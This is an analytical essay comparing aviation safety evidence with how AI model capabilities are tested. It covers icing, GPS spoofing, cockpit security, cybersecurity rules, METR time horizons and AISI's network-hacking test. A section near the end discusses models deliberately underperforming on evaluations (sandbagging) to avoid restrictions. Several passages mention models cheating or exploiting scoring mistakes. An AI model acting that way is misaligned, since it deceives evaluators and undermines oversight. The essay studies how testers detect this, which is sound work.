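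The remedy did not depend on proving that explanation. Airlines went back to an earlier version of the software, L103+, which had already flown in the same radiation. If something in L104 caused the drop, removing L104 solves the problem whether or not a particle triggered the drop, but a cause outside L104 may still be in the fleet.

### A slow change in turbulence

Clear-air turbulence occurs away from storms, often near the jet stream, and pilots cannot see it. *Evidence for Large Increases in Clear-Air Turbulence Over the Past Four Decades* (Prosser, Williams and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study to find a trend. It estimated that severe turbulence at an average point over the North Atlantic rose 55 percent, from 17.7 hours in 1979 to 27.4 hours in 2020. Moderate or worse turbulence rose 37 percent, from 70 to 96.1 hours.

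These figures are estimates from past winds, not direct measurements from aircraft. The researchers calculated 21 indicators of turbulence from a reconstruction of the weather, which combines old observations with a computer model. The model's grid squares are about 30 kilometres across, while the eddies that shake an airliner are usually about a kilometre across or less. Changes in the quality of observations since 1979 could also affect the trend. The case for an increase is good, because the study found that wind shear has strengthened, as physicists expect in a warming climate, but the exact percentages are less certain.

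It is also unclear what the trend means for wing strength. Limit gusts are much rarer than ordinary severe turbulence, and many of them may come from storms. If they did become 55 percent more common, an aircraft would meet one about every 45,000 flight hours instead of every 70,000. In the earlier load-alleviation example, the rate of catastrophe would rise from 1 to about 1.5 per billion flight hours. Engineers would have to correct the figure but could still use the same method.

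The more immediate danger is to people who are not wearing seat belts. In *Preventing Turbulence-Related Injuries in Air Carrier Operations* (2021), the NTSB found that turbulence was involved in more than a third of US airline accidents from 2009 to 2018. Most of the turbulence accidents caused serious injuries but no damage to the aircraft.

Regulators have not changed the reference gusts in response to this trend. They have time to check it, since airliners carry recorders and such trends develop over decades.

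### Why some repairs were faster than others

In each of the three completed or partly completed repairs, an incident or test results pointed to a problem, experts worked out a likely mechanism, and a regulator then ordered a change to every affected aircraft. The time this took varied greatly.

| Hazard | Starting point | Time to first restriction | Time to a longer-term remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
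| Large-drop icing | Roselawn crash, October 1994 | Less than 19 months | 20 years, for new designs |
| 5G interference | RTCA warning, October 2020 | 14 months | 3 years for the first airline upgrades, about 10 for new altimeters |
| A320 flight-control software | JetBlue incident, October 2025 | 29 days | The same 29 days, if L104 was the cause |

The table is generous to the icing case, because the incidents before Roselawn had already revealed the problem.

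The A320 repair was fast because a replacement already existed and mechanics could install it quickly. Altimeters needed new filters or new hardware. For large drops, the FAA had to describe weather that its rules had left out and find ways for manufacturers to show that a design was safe in it.

After the accident and the A320 incident, investigators could examine recorders and surviving parts. The manufacturers could explain how the systems worked, and the regulators could ground aircraft before anyone had proved the cause.

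These repairs also lasted because the hazards did not adapt to them. Extending the deice boots does not make supercooled drops larger, and protecting some data does not make radiation more likely to hit the rest. An engineer who understands the mechanism can use that knowledge for as long as the aircraft flies.

The FAA has had to revisit the 5G case several times as phone companies added frequencies and transmitters. The companies were trying to serve more customers, not to defeat the altimeters' filters, and they shared their plans and lowered their power near runways. An attacker who transmits false satellite-navigation signals, however, is trying to mislead aircraft and can change the signal when a filter starts to block it.

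## How does aviation deal with people who mean harm?

Aviation leaves deliberate attacks out of its main safety calculations and handles them under separate rules. Those rules rely on other kinds of evidence, because nobody can measure how often people will attack aircraft, or how they will do it, the way researchers could measure how often airliners meet strong gusts.

The FAA guidance on system safety counts a baggage fire as an external event, but its definition of external events "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The same words appear in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the current rules.

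The exclusion depends on intent. A fire started by a battery in a suitcase is an external event, but the same fire lit on purpose by a passenger isn't. The definition also includes the condition of navigation services, so an engineer must consider a satellite signal that fades but can leave out one that somebody fakes. When a manufacturer shows that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, it has shown this only for accidents.

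### How accident figures treat attacks

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counted four fatal accidents in 2015, all involving turboprops, with 136 deaths. IATA's count excluded two airliners that people destroyed on purpose, killing 374 people, almost three times as many. In March a co-pilot flew a Germanwings Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In October a bomb brought down a Metrojet Airbus A321 over Egypt's Sinai peninsula, killing 224.

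Counting attacks separately from accidents makes sense because engineers use accident rates to judge whether better designs, training and maintenance are working, and a single bombing could hide years of progress. For US airlines, the NTSB includes the four aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001 in its totals of accidents and deaths but leaves them out of its accident rates.

A passenger who wants to know the chance of dying on a flight needs the counts for both accidents and attacks. The accident rate is good evidence of how well aviation handles failures, weather and mistakes, but very weak evidence of how well it handles attacks.

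### Threats written into the design rules

Section 25.795, "Security considerations", is the main federal rule that requires an airliner's design to account for attackers. The Federal Register notice *Security Related Considerations in the Design and Operation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) introduced most of its present text and describes its history.

Pilots' representatives proposed aircraft design standards after the bombings and hijackings of the 1960s to early 1980s. The work became more urgent in December 1988, when a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, adopted new design standards in 1997. The FAA added the cockpit-door standard to its rules in January 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and the rest in October 2008, almost 20 years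 after Lockerbie.

Each requirement starts from a particular kind of attack.

| Assumed attack | What the design must do |
|---|---|
| An intruder tries to break into the cockpit | Resist forced entry and withstand impacts of 300 joules |
| Someone in the cabin fires a gun or sets off a fragmentation device | Stop the bullets or fragments from entering the cockpit |
| The crew find a bomb in flight | Provide a "least risk bomb location", where an explosion would do as little damage as possible to vital structure and systems |
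| A bomb or firebomb goes off on board | Limit smoke in the cockpit and cabin, keep the cargo fire-suppression system working and keep duplicate vital systems apart |
| Someone hides a weapon on board | Make objects hard to hide and easy to find in a simple search |

The last three rows apply to airliners with more than 60 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 100,000 pounds (45 tonnes).

The rules express these attacks as quantities an engineer can test or measure. An impact of 300 joules has roughly the energy of a 75-kilogram person running into the door at 10 kilometres an hour. The FAA's *Security considerations* (2002), the first version of the section, also required the door handle to withstand a steady pull of 250 pounds (1,113 newtons). For bullets, it used a protection level from a US standard for body armour.

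For bombs, the rule requires designers to separate duplicate systems, where practicable, by at least the diameter of an imaginary sphere:

D = 2√(H₀ / π)

H₀ is the area, in square feet, of a hole that a related rule on cabin pressure requires the aircraft to survive, and D is the diameter of a round hole with that area. H₀ depends on the cross-section of the fuselage. A fuselage 13 feet (4 metres) across gives an H₀ of about 6 square feet and a D of about 2.8 feet (0.84 metres). H₀ never has to exceed 20 square feet, so the required distance never exceeds 5.05 feet (1.54 metres).

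In this calculation, an engineer assumes that a bomb explodes, without estimating how likely that is, and checks whether the second system lies outside the sphere. The FAA also has engineers assume ordinary icing, but the icing values come from measurements in clouds, while a bomber can choose a larger bomb than the engineer assumed. Separation by 5.05 feet is strong evidence that one system will survive damage of the assumed size, but weak evidence that one will survive anything larger.

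Boeing and the US airlines' trade association asked the FAA to withdraw or delay the 2008 rule, partly because they wanted a formal risk analysis first. Such an analysis would have to estimate how often terrorists will try to bomb airliners. Past attacks are a poor guide to that, since terrorists consider existing defences when they choose targets.

Some of the protection also depends on secrecy. The FAA (2008) guidance on the least risk bomb location refers to recommended airline procedures available only to people with a certified need to know. A bomber could plan around these procedures if they were published, whereas publishing everything the government knows about gusts would not make them more dangerous.

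### The cockpit door and the Germanwings crash

The FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) required stronger cockpit doors on new designs and on many airliners already in service. Its original text covered only the door and its fittings. The 2010 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security considerations* also covered the wall around the door and any other boundary that an intruder could reach from the cabin. An intruder could bypass a strong door if the panel beside it were weak enough to kick through.

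Both versions were meant to stop an attacker in the cabin. The FAA (2008) guidance lets designers assume that bullets and fragments will be a threat "only from any normal passenger-accessible location".

On Germanwings Flight 9525, on 24 March 2015, the attacker was inside the cockpit. French investigators found that after the captain stepped out, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in. On the flight out that morning, the co-pilot had briefly selected the same altitude several times while alone, apparently as a rehearsal.

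The door has a keypad so that the crew can enter if the pilots collapse. Someone in the cockpit can block the keypad for several minutes, because otherwise a hijacker could force a flight attendant to give up the code. The co-pilot used this protection against hijackers to keep out the captain.

The door resisted forced entry, as its makers' tests had shown it would. The error was in the list of attackers, which left out anyone already in the cockpit, and a stronger door would not have corrected it. A stronger wing is safer in any gust, but making the cockpit harder to enter from the cabin also gives more power to whoever is already inside.

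The remedies therefore concerned people. Within days, EASA recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it allowed airlines to drop this practice if their own risk assessments supported it. European rules later required a psychological assessment of pilots before they start flying for an airline. These measures reduce the danger from an insider, but their effect is much harder to test than a door's resistance to a blow.

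Regulators have also kept working on the original threat. A locked cockpit door still leaves an intruder one obvious opportunity, when a pilot opens it to use the lavatory or collect a meal. The FAA (2023) now requires newly built airliners to have a second barrier, which the crew must close and lock whenever they open the cockpit door in flight. According to Airways, the barrier must delay an intruder for at least five seconds, long enough for the crew to shut the cockpit door.

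Airlines had until 31 July 2026, almost 25 years after the hijackings of 2001, to have cockpit barriers on newly delivered aircraft. AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay* reports that JetBlue asked for another year because Airbus had no certified barrier ready for the A220.

### Protection against computer attacks

Older airliners had few connections through which an outsider could reach their computers. Newer ones exchange data with airports, satellites, maintenance laptops and portable devices. The FAA decided that its existing rules did not adequately address this danger, and starting with the Boeing 787, it began adding special conditions to each new airliner approval.

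The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) counts 68 sets of these conditions from 2013 to 2022. They generally require an applicant to isolate the aircraft's systems or protect them against unauthorised access from inside or outside the aircraft. The applicant must also prevent harmful changes to the systems needed for safe flight, and set out procedures to maintain the protection in service.

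The 2024 proposal would turn these conditions into permanent rules. An applicant would have to list the ways an attack could affect the aircraft, judge how severe each effect would be and how likely someone is to exploit the weakness behind it, and reduce the risks as far as safety requires. The rules would also cover engine and propeller controls, but not weaknesses that cannot affect flight safety, such as a flaw in the device that reads passengers' credit cards.

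EASA finished its equivalent rules in July 2020, but the FAA was still issuing special conditions on 1 June 2026, this time for Honeywell's changes to the Boeing 757-200, which first flew in 1982. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted that day that the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. In July the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described the rule as a proposal.

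New aircraft still have protection during the delay because the special conditions already impose much the same requirements. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) explains how applicants meet them. The applicant gives the FAA a risk assessment, and FAA engineers examine the aircraft's architecture and decide how to address the risks. The applicant then tests a prototype under FAA-approved plans to show that the protections are in place and work as intended.

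Security work continues after an aircraft is approved. If the aircraft's protection depends on action by the airline, the airline must run a network security programme. It has to control who can reach the aircraft's systems and software, identify new threats, and detect and recover from incidents. A wing also needs inspection in service, but mainly because metal cracks and corrodes, whereas software can become less secure without changing, because somebody discovers a flaw in it.

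Regulators can also order a fix later, as they do after an accident. In February 2026 the FAA adopted a directive requiring locks on network connections in certain Bombardier aircraft to prevent unauthorised access, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Canada's regulator had issued its own directive 13 months earlier.

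GAO found that the FAA's process for approving aircraft followed all the main practices that auditors had identified for reducing cyber risk. But the FAA had fully achieved only three of the seven objectives for defending its own networks and systems, and only one of seven FAA offices could show that it was monitoring its progress as the agency's strategy required. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees airport security, was relying on a 2018 cybersecurity plan that did not specify what each of its offices should do. Three of the 11 companies and organisations that GAO consulted had trouble understanding the TSA's role.

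A 1 April 2026 audit of 45 FAA systems also found problems on the ground. The systems are used in air traffic control and related work, and their compromise could have severe or catastrophic effects. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the FAA was following outdated security standards and failing to track and correct known weaknesses.

In 2026, GAO knew of no successful cyberattack on the electronic systems that control and navigate an aircraft. Its *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) had said much the same. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the same number of years without a wing failure, because every flight loads the wing, while most flights may involve no serious attempt to attack the computers. A careful intruder might also leave no obvious trace. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to set up a process for regularly checking aircraft software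 for signs of compromise.

### Trying to prove the protection wrong

Two industry standards published by RTCA describe in more detail how to produce the security evidence. The FAA accepts both as a means of compliance. DO-326A sets out the process, from defining what needs protection to planning the work with the regulator. DO-356A describes methods for carrying it out.

In one method, called refutation, testers try to show that a security claim is false. Suppose a device sends flight data to cabin screens and should block any traffic in the other direction. An ordinary test checks that passengers see the right altitude and that the device rejects a forbidden command. In a refutation test, engineers might flood the device with malformed messages, search it for known flaws or try to break in as an attacker would.

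DO-356A calls for this work for the protections that matter most. The standard is not law, so an applicant can use another method if the FAA agrees.

The standards keep aviation's scale of severity, from minor to catastrophic, but they do not require engineers to assign a probability to an attack. Engineers instead rate the threat at one of several ordered levels. They may consider how exposed a system is, how much skill and equipment an attack would need, and how well the protection works. A level such as "low" is a judgment, so multiplying it by a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour does not produce a meaningful number.

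A failed attempt at refutation is also limited evidence. If a team of five attacks a device for three weeks and finds nothing, that is good evidence that a similar team with similar access would need more than three weeks. It doesn't show that a larger team would fail, or that the device will resist methods invented later. Anyone judging the result needs to know who tried, what they knew, what they could reach and how long they had. The same limits apply when developers test the safeguards on AI models.

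Airport screening is a simpler example. In a covert test, an investigator poses as a passenger and tries to carry a hidden weapon or imitation bomb through a checkpoint. ABC News reported in June 2015 that Department of Homeland Security investigators had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 96 percent. In November 2017 it reported that screeners had failed about 80 percent of the time in a newer round of tests.

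These figures measure how often screeners missed objects that investigators had planned how to hide. The rate may be different for weapons that passengers bring to airports, because many of those passengers have simply forgotten what is in their bags. The fall from 96 to 80 percent does not prove that screening improved, because the second group of investigators may have used easier or harder methods.

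Still, 67 successes in 70 attempts show that the checkpoints did not reliably stop a well-prepared smuggler. Ordinary screening records could not have shown this, because they list only the weapons that officers found. If the investigators had failed all 70 times, the result would have been much less conclusive, because a terrorist might know a trick that the investigators did not.

### False satellite signals

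A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of very weak radio signals. Jamming drowns out the signals, and the receiver usually reports the loss. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver may show a wrong position without warning. Ordinary civil GPS signals carry nothing that lets a receiver check who sent them.

Engineers connected GPS to other aircraft equipment on the assumption that the signal was reliable. The terrain warning system, for example, compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. If a spoofer moves the apparent position into a mountain range, the system may sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising safely over the sea. If the spoofer moves the position away from real mountains, the system may give no warning. Spoofing can also change the aircraft's clock and shift its position on the pilots' map, and some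 systems do not recover until after landing.

Repeated false alarms may also dull crews' reactions, as the FAA feared with 5G, or lead crews to switch off the terrain warning function.

The interference has become common. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. According to a report by countries around the Baltic Sea, jamming and spoofing affected nearly 123,000 flights in the region in the first four months of 2025, including more than a quarter of all flights there in April. The Baltic figures are not directly comparable with OPSGROUP's because they include jamming and cover a single region.

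Much of this interference is a side effect of war. Armed forces send false signals to confuse drones and missiles, and airliners flying through the area receive them too. The forces may have no interest in the airliners, but they change their signals in response to the other side's weapons, so the interference that airliners face also changes.

The FAA's system-safety guidance leaves out intentional acts. Its cybersecurity proposal lists GPS data among the possible routes of attack but excludes electromagnetic jamming from its definition of an attack. A false GPS signal that corrupts an aircraft's data could therefore fall under the proposed rule, while a signal that only blocks reception would not.

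A second GAO report, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), concentrates on radio signals. It found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the possible remedies, and could not detect all such attacks as they happened. The report also warned that some of the systems that carry text messages between controllers and pilots have weak checks on the sender or none. An attacker could, for instance, send a crew a false message cancelling their clearance.

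In ClearanceJobs' *Government watchdog warned more needs to be done with commercial airplane security* (2026), Eliran Almog calls the separation of aircraft networks "a static defense against a dynamic threat". Almog has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs a company that sells aviation cybersecurity. Spoofing supports his point, because the false position arrives through the same antenna the aircraft uses for real ones and so does not need to break through the separation.

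When an attacker spoofs GPS, crews can fall back on ground beacons, which the attacker does not control, and on inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movements without any outside signal. The inertial sensors are a less certain backup on aircraft that use GPS to correct them, because a false GPS position may have corrupted their readings too.

### How an attacker changes the calculation

The load-alleviation system in the earlier example met its target because limit gusts (10⁻⁵ per hour) rarely coincide with the loss of both channels (probability 10⁻⁴).

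Now suppose both channels run the same software and an attacker finds a flaw that lets him switch off a channel, so he can use it on both. While the attack lasts, the second probability rises from 10⁻⁴ to 1, and the rate of catastrophe rises to 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the target. If he waits for a day when forecasters expect violent storms, the first probability rises too.

To find the average rate over the whole fleet, an analyst would also need to know how many total hours such attacks will last. That depends on whether anyone finds the flaw and wants to use it, so the analyst can't get the number from records of past flights.

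Part of the FAA's reasoning still helps against attackers. The agency's ban on catastrophic single failures also covers any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent. An engineer applying this principle to attacks would treat two channels with the same flaw as one. The remedy might be different software in each channel, or a mechanical limit that no software can override.

Aviation has replaced other parts of its evidence when it has to consider an attacker.

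| Evidence about accidents | Why an attacker undermines it | What aviation uses against attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Measured frequency of a hazard | The attacker chooses when and how to strike | A list of named threats, such as a 300-joule blow to the door |
| Low probability that several protections fail together | One attack may defeat them all | Protection that must work if the attack happens, such as separated systems |
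| Tests that a system does its job | The attacker looks for conditions that nobody tested | Attempts to defeat the protection, such as break-in tests and covert screening tests |
| Years of service without a failure | Attackers may not have tried yet, or may have found a new method | Continual review of threats and weaknesses |

The evidence in the third and fourth rows adds to the older evidence, which is still needed because a security device must also do its ordinary job and survive years of wear.

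The results of physical tests also still apply when someone is attacking. A door that withstood 300 joules in a test will withstand 300 joules from a hijacker, and so will every other door that conforms to the design. Engineers can therefore add a new threat to the list and work out how the same door will respond to it.

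## Does testing an AI model measure a fixed capability?

An airliner's stall speed is the lowest speed at which its wings can hold it up in steady flight. It depends on things like weight and flap setting, whose effects engineers can calculate. A later pilot can't lower it by flying more skillfully. Someone would have to change the aircraft, and a change to an approved design needs its own approval.

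An AI test measures the model together with how the testers used it, so later users may get better results from the same model.

### How one model gives different results

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model's results can improve a great deal even if the weights don't change. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find a security flaw in a large program. She asks in one sentence and gets a vague list of possible problems.

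She then writes a better prompt, which describes the program, includes an example of a flaw and asks the model to work step by step. Next she gives the model tools to run the program and test whether a suspected flaw makes it crash. This requires a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results.

She can also allow more computing time, for one long attempt or many short ones. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Finally, she can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of flaws experts have found. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it usually costs far less than the original training.

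If she had stopped after the first prompt, she would have shown only that the model did not find the flaw with that prompt, no tools and little time, though she might have concluded that it could not find it. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Test results also depend on luck. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts will fail five times in a row 95 percent of the time, but someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

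A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because it shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. Testers still have to check that the success is genuine, since models sometimes exploit mistakes in the scoring.

### How much elicitation changes the score

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these effects. It compares the amount of computing used to train a model, C, with the amount that would have been needed to reach the improved score through training alone, C′. The ratio C′ / C is the "compute-equivalent gain".

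Researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped the model more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with before |
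|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | The same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains applied to only one kind of task. Still, the pattern was clear enough to show that people with little money could improve a model that was very expensive to train.

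Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, and recent studies have focused on computing time. The largest, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge.

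Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other they told it only that they had saved the answer. The model could keep submitting answers until it had used 5 million to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. The researchers also used data from two earlier sets of hacking tests. They kept their methods simple, so even these scores are lower bounds.

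AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's short hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. In a longer exercise called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

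More computing did not help on a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. This is a problem for safety testing, because hacking is one of the dangerous abilities that testers most want to rule out.

Each further gain also takes more tokens. In another analysis of hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds 20 points, the next 20 points would take a billion tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it examined. It estimated that a model trained with a tenth as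 much computing power needs about 25 times as much when it runs to perform equally well. A hasty tester can therefore miss a lot of capability, but better elicitation doesn't make every model capable of everything.

### Measuring capability in human hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to have a 50 percent chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model is usually several times faster.

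METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes on the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

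The horizon is an average, and it can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also puts work into elicitation. It first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits the model and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The main test uses different tasks. Afterwards, reviewers look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens.

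That last check matters because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the 80 percent time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

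By early 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. Its February estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Making new tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

METR has since added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

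Work that depends on judgment is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are also lower bounds on what the models can do, but they are harder to follow up because a person has to judge each new attempt.

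### The Zero Energy test

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether a model could break into a well-protected system on its own. The designers analysed the likely threats, reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately include a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

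If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 let testers be 95 percent confident that the true success rate under those conditions is above 78 percent. But three of the conditions would differ in many real attacks.

First, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. This makes sense in a test of capability, because a refusal would show only that the model was unwilling to help. But it also means the result doesn't apply directly to the public version.

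Second, no security team was watching the network, so Zero Energy did not test evasion. In a real company, somebody might notice the intruder and shut it out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100 percent in simulated network attacks, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evasion, it found almost no progress, with scores of 52 and 51 percent.

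Third, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Without the error, they might have taken longer or failed more often. If the error also affected GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, that model's failures suggest that the error alone did not make the network easy.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets. AISI showed what the model could do in one network, and Irregular's failures don't establish the most it could do in others.

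OpenAI took this uncertainty into account before it released the first Astra model. Its highest danger level for hacking, "Critical", includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said that early test results were too strong to rule this level out. The FAA takes the same approach to weather for which an applicant has no data.

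### When a model fails on purpose

The discussion so far assumes that the model is trying to do well, but a model might also underperform deliberately, for example because it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions or more training. To do so, it would first have to recognise that it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

Better prompts may not help, because a model that deliberately underperforms can do so with any prompt. Fine-tuning is harder to resist. Testers can train the model on correct solutions to some tasks and then test it on others. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill.

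A jump in performance after training doesn't show why the model failed before. The model may have been hiding the ability or may have misunderstood what kind of answer the testers wanted. If the training used thousands of examples, it may also have taught the model a new ability rather than uncovered an old one.

If the score stays low after training, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been poor. Testers may have no correct solutions to train the model on when the task is a new kind of attack. They can instead reward the model's own successful attempts, but this fails if the model never succeeds, which it could ensure by deliberately avoiding every promising approach.

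Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some bad behaviour. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. This evidence depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer, and on the developer answering honestly.

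### Margins and repeated tests

Developers still have to decide whether to release a model when they have only lower bounds on its capabilities. They can support that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how such an argument could work for a model too weak to be dangerous.

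To argue that a model can't cause harm, evaluators can start with a specific danger, such as the model helping someone without hacking skills attack as effectively as a trained beginner. They then test the model on tasks that require those skills. Concluding "the model can't cause this harm" from "the model failed these tasks" requires assuming that both the tasks and the test conditions represent the real world. That assumption fails if elicitation is weak, meaning that the testers don't draw out the model's full abilities.

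A developer can make the assumption more credible by stating in advance which prompts, tools, token budgets and training it will try, and when it will stop. Otherwise it could stop as soon as it gets a reassuring result. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer normally agrees with the regulator on how it will show compliance before it runs the test. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that makes a result informative by checking when extra computing stops helping a model complete harder tasks.

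The developer can also leave a "safety buffer", as Davidson and colleagues suggested, by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

AISI's figures give an idea of how large the buffer might have to be. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when its hacking horizon reaches 16 hours. A test with 2.5 million tokens gives 2 hours, so the model looks safe by a factor of eight. With 50 million tokens, the same model might reach 14 hours, and a slightly better scaffold could raise that to 16. The factor of 1.5 used for aircraft wings would be much too small here, and nobody has decades of experience to show what factor would be enough.

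Because tools keep improving, developers also need to repeat the tests after release. A lower price per token can be reason enough to retest, because more people can then afford to use more tokens. If a new test goes badly, a company that runs the model on its own computers can add restrictions or withdraw it, but a company that has published the weights can't recall other people's copies. Goemans and colleagues note that the case for releasing a model's weights needs more foresight, and it probably needs a wider margin as well.

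### Can forecasts make up for incomplete tests?

The best reply to all this is that capability grows in a fairly regular way. If testers know how scores rise with computing time and how fast new models improve, they can estimate what they haven't measured and set the margin to match. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's measure, but quotes a forecasting group that called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

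The trend also holds under some changes in method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

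But the trend has become steeper. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, METR put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and tenfold if it doubles every 110 days, so a one-year forecast based on the old trend would be too low by a factor of about three.

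The measured rate of progress also depends on how many tokens a model may use per task. AISI had estimated that hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applied to the earlier estimate, that difference would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months and raise annual growth from about sixfold to seventeenfold.

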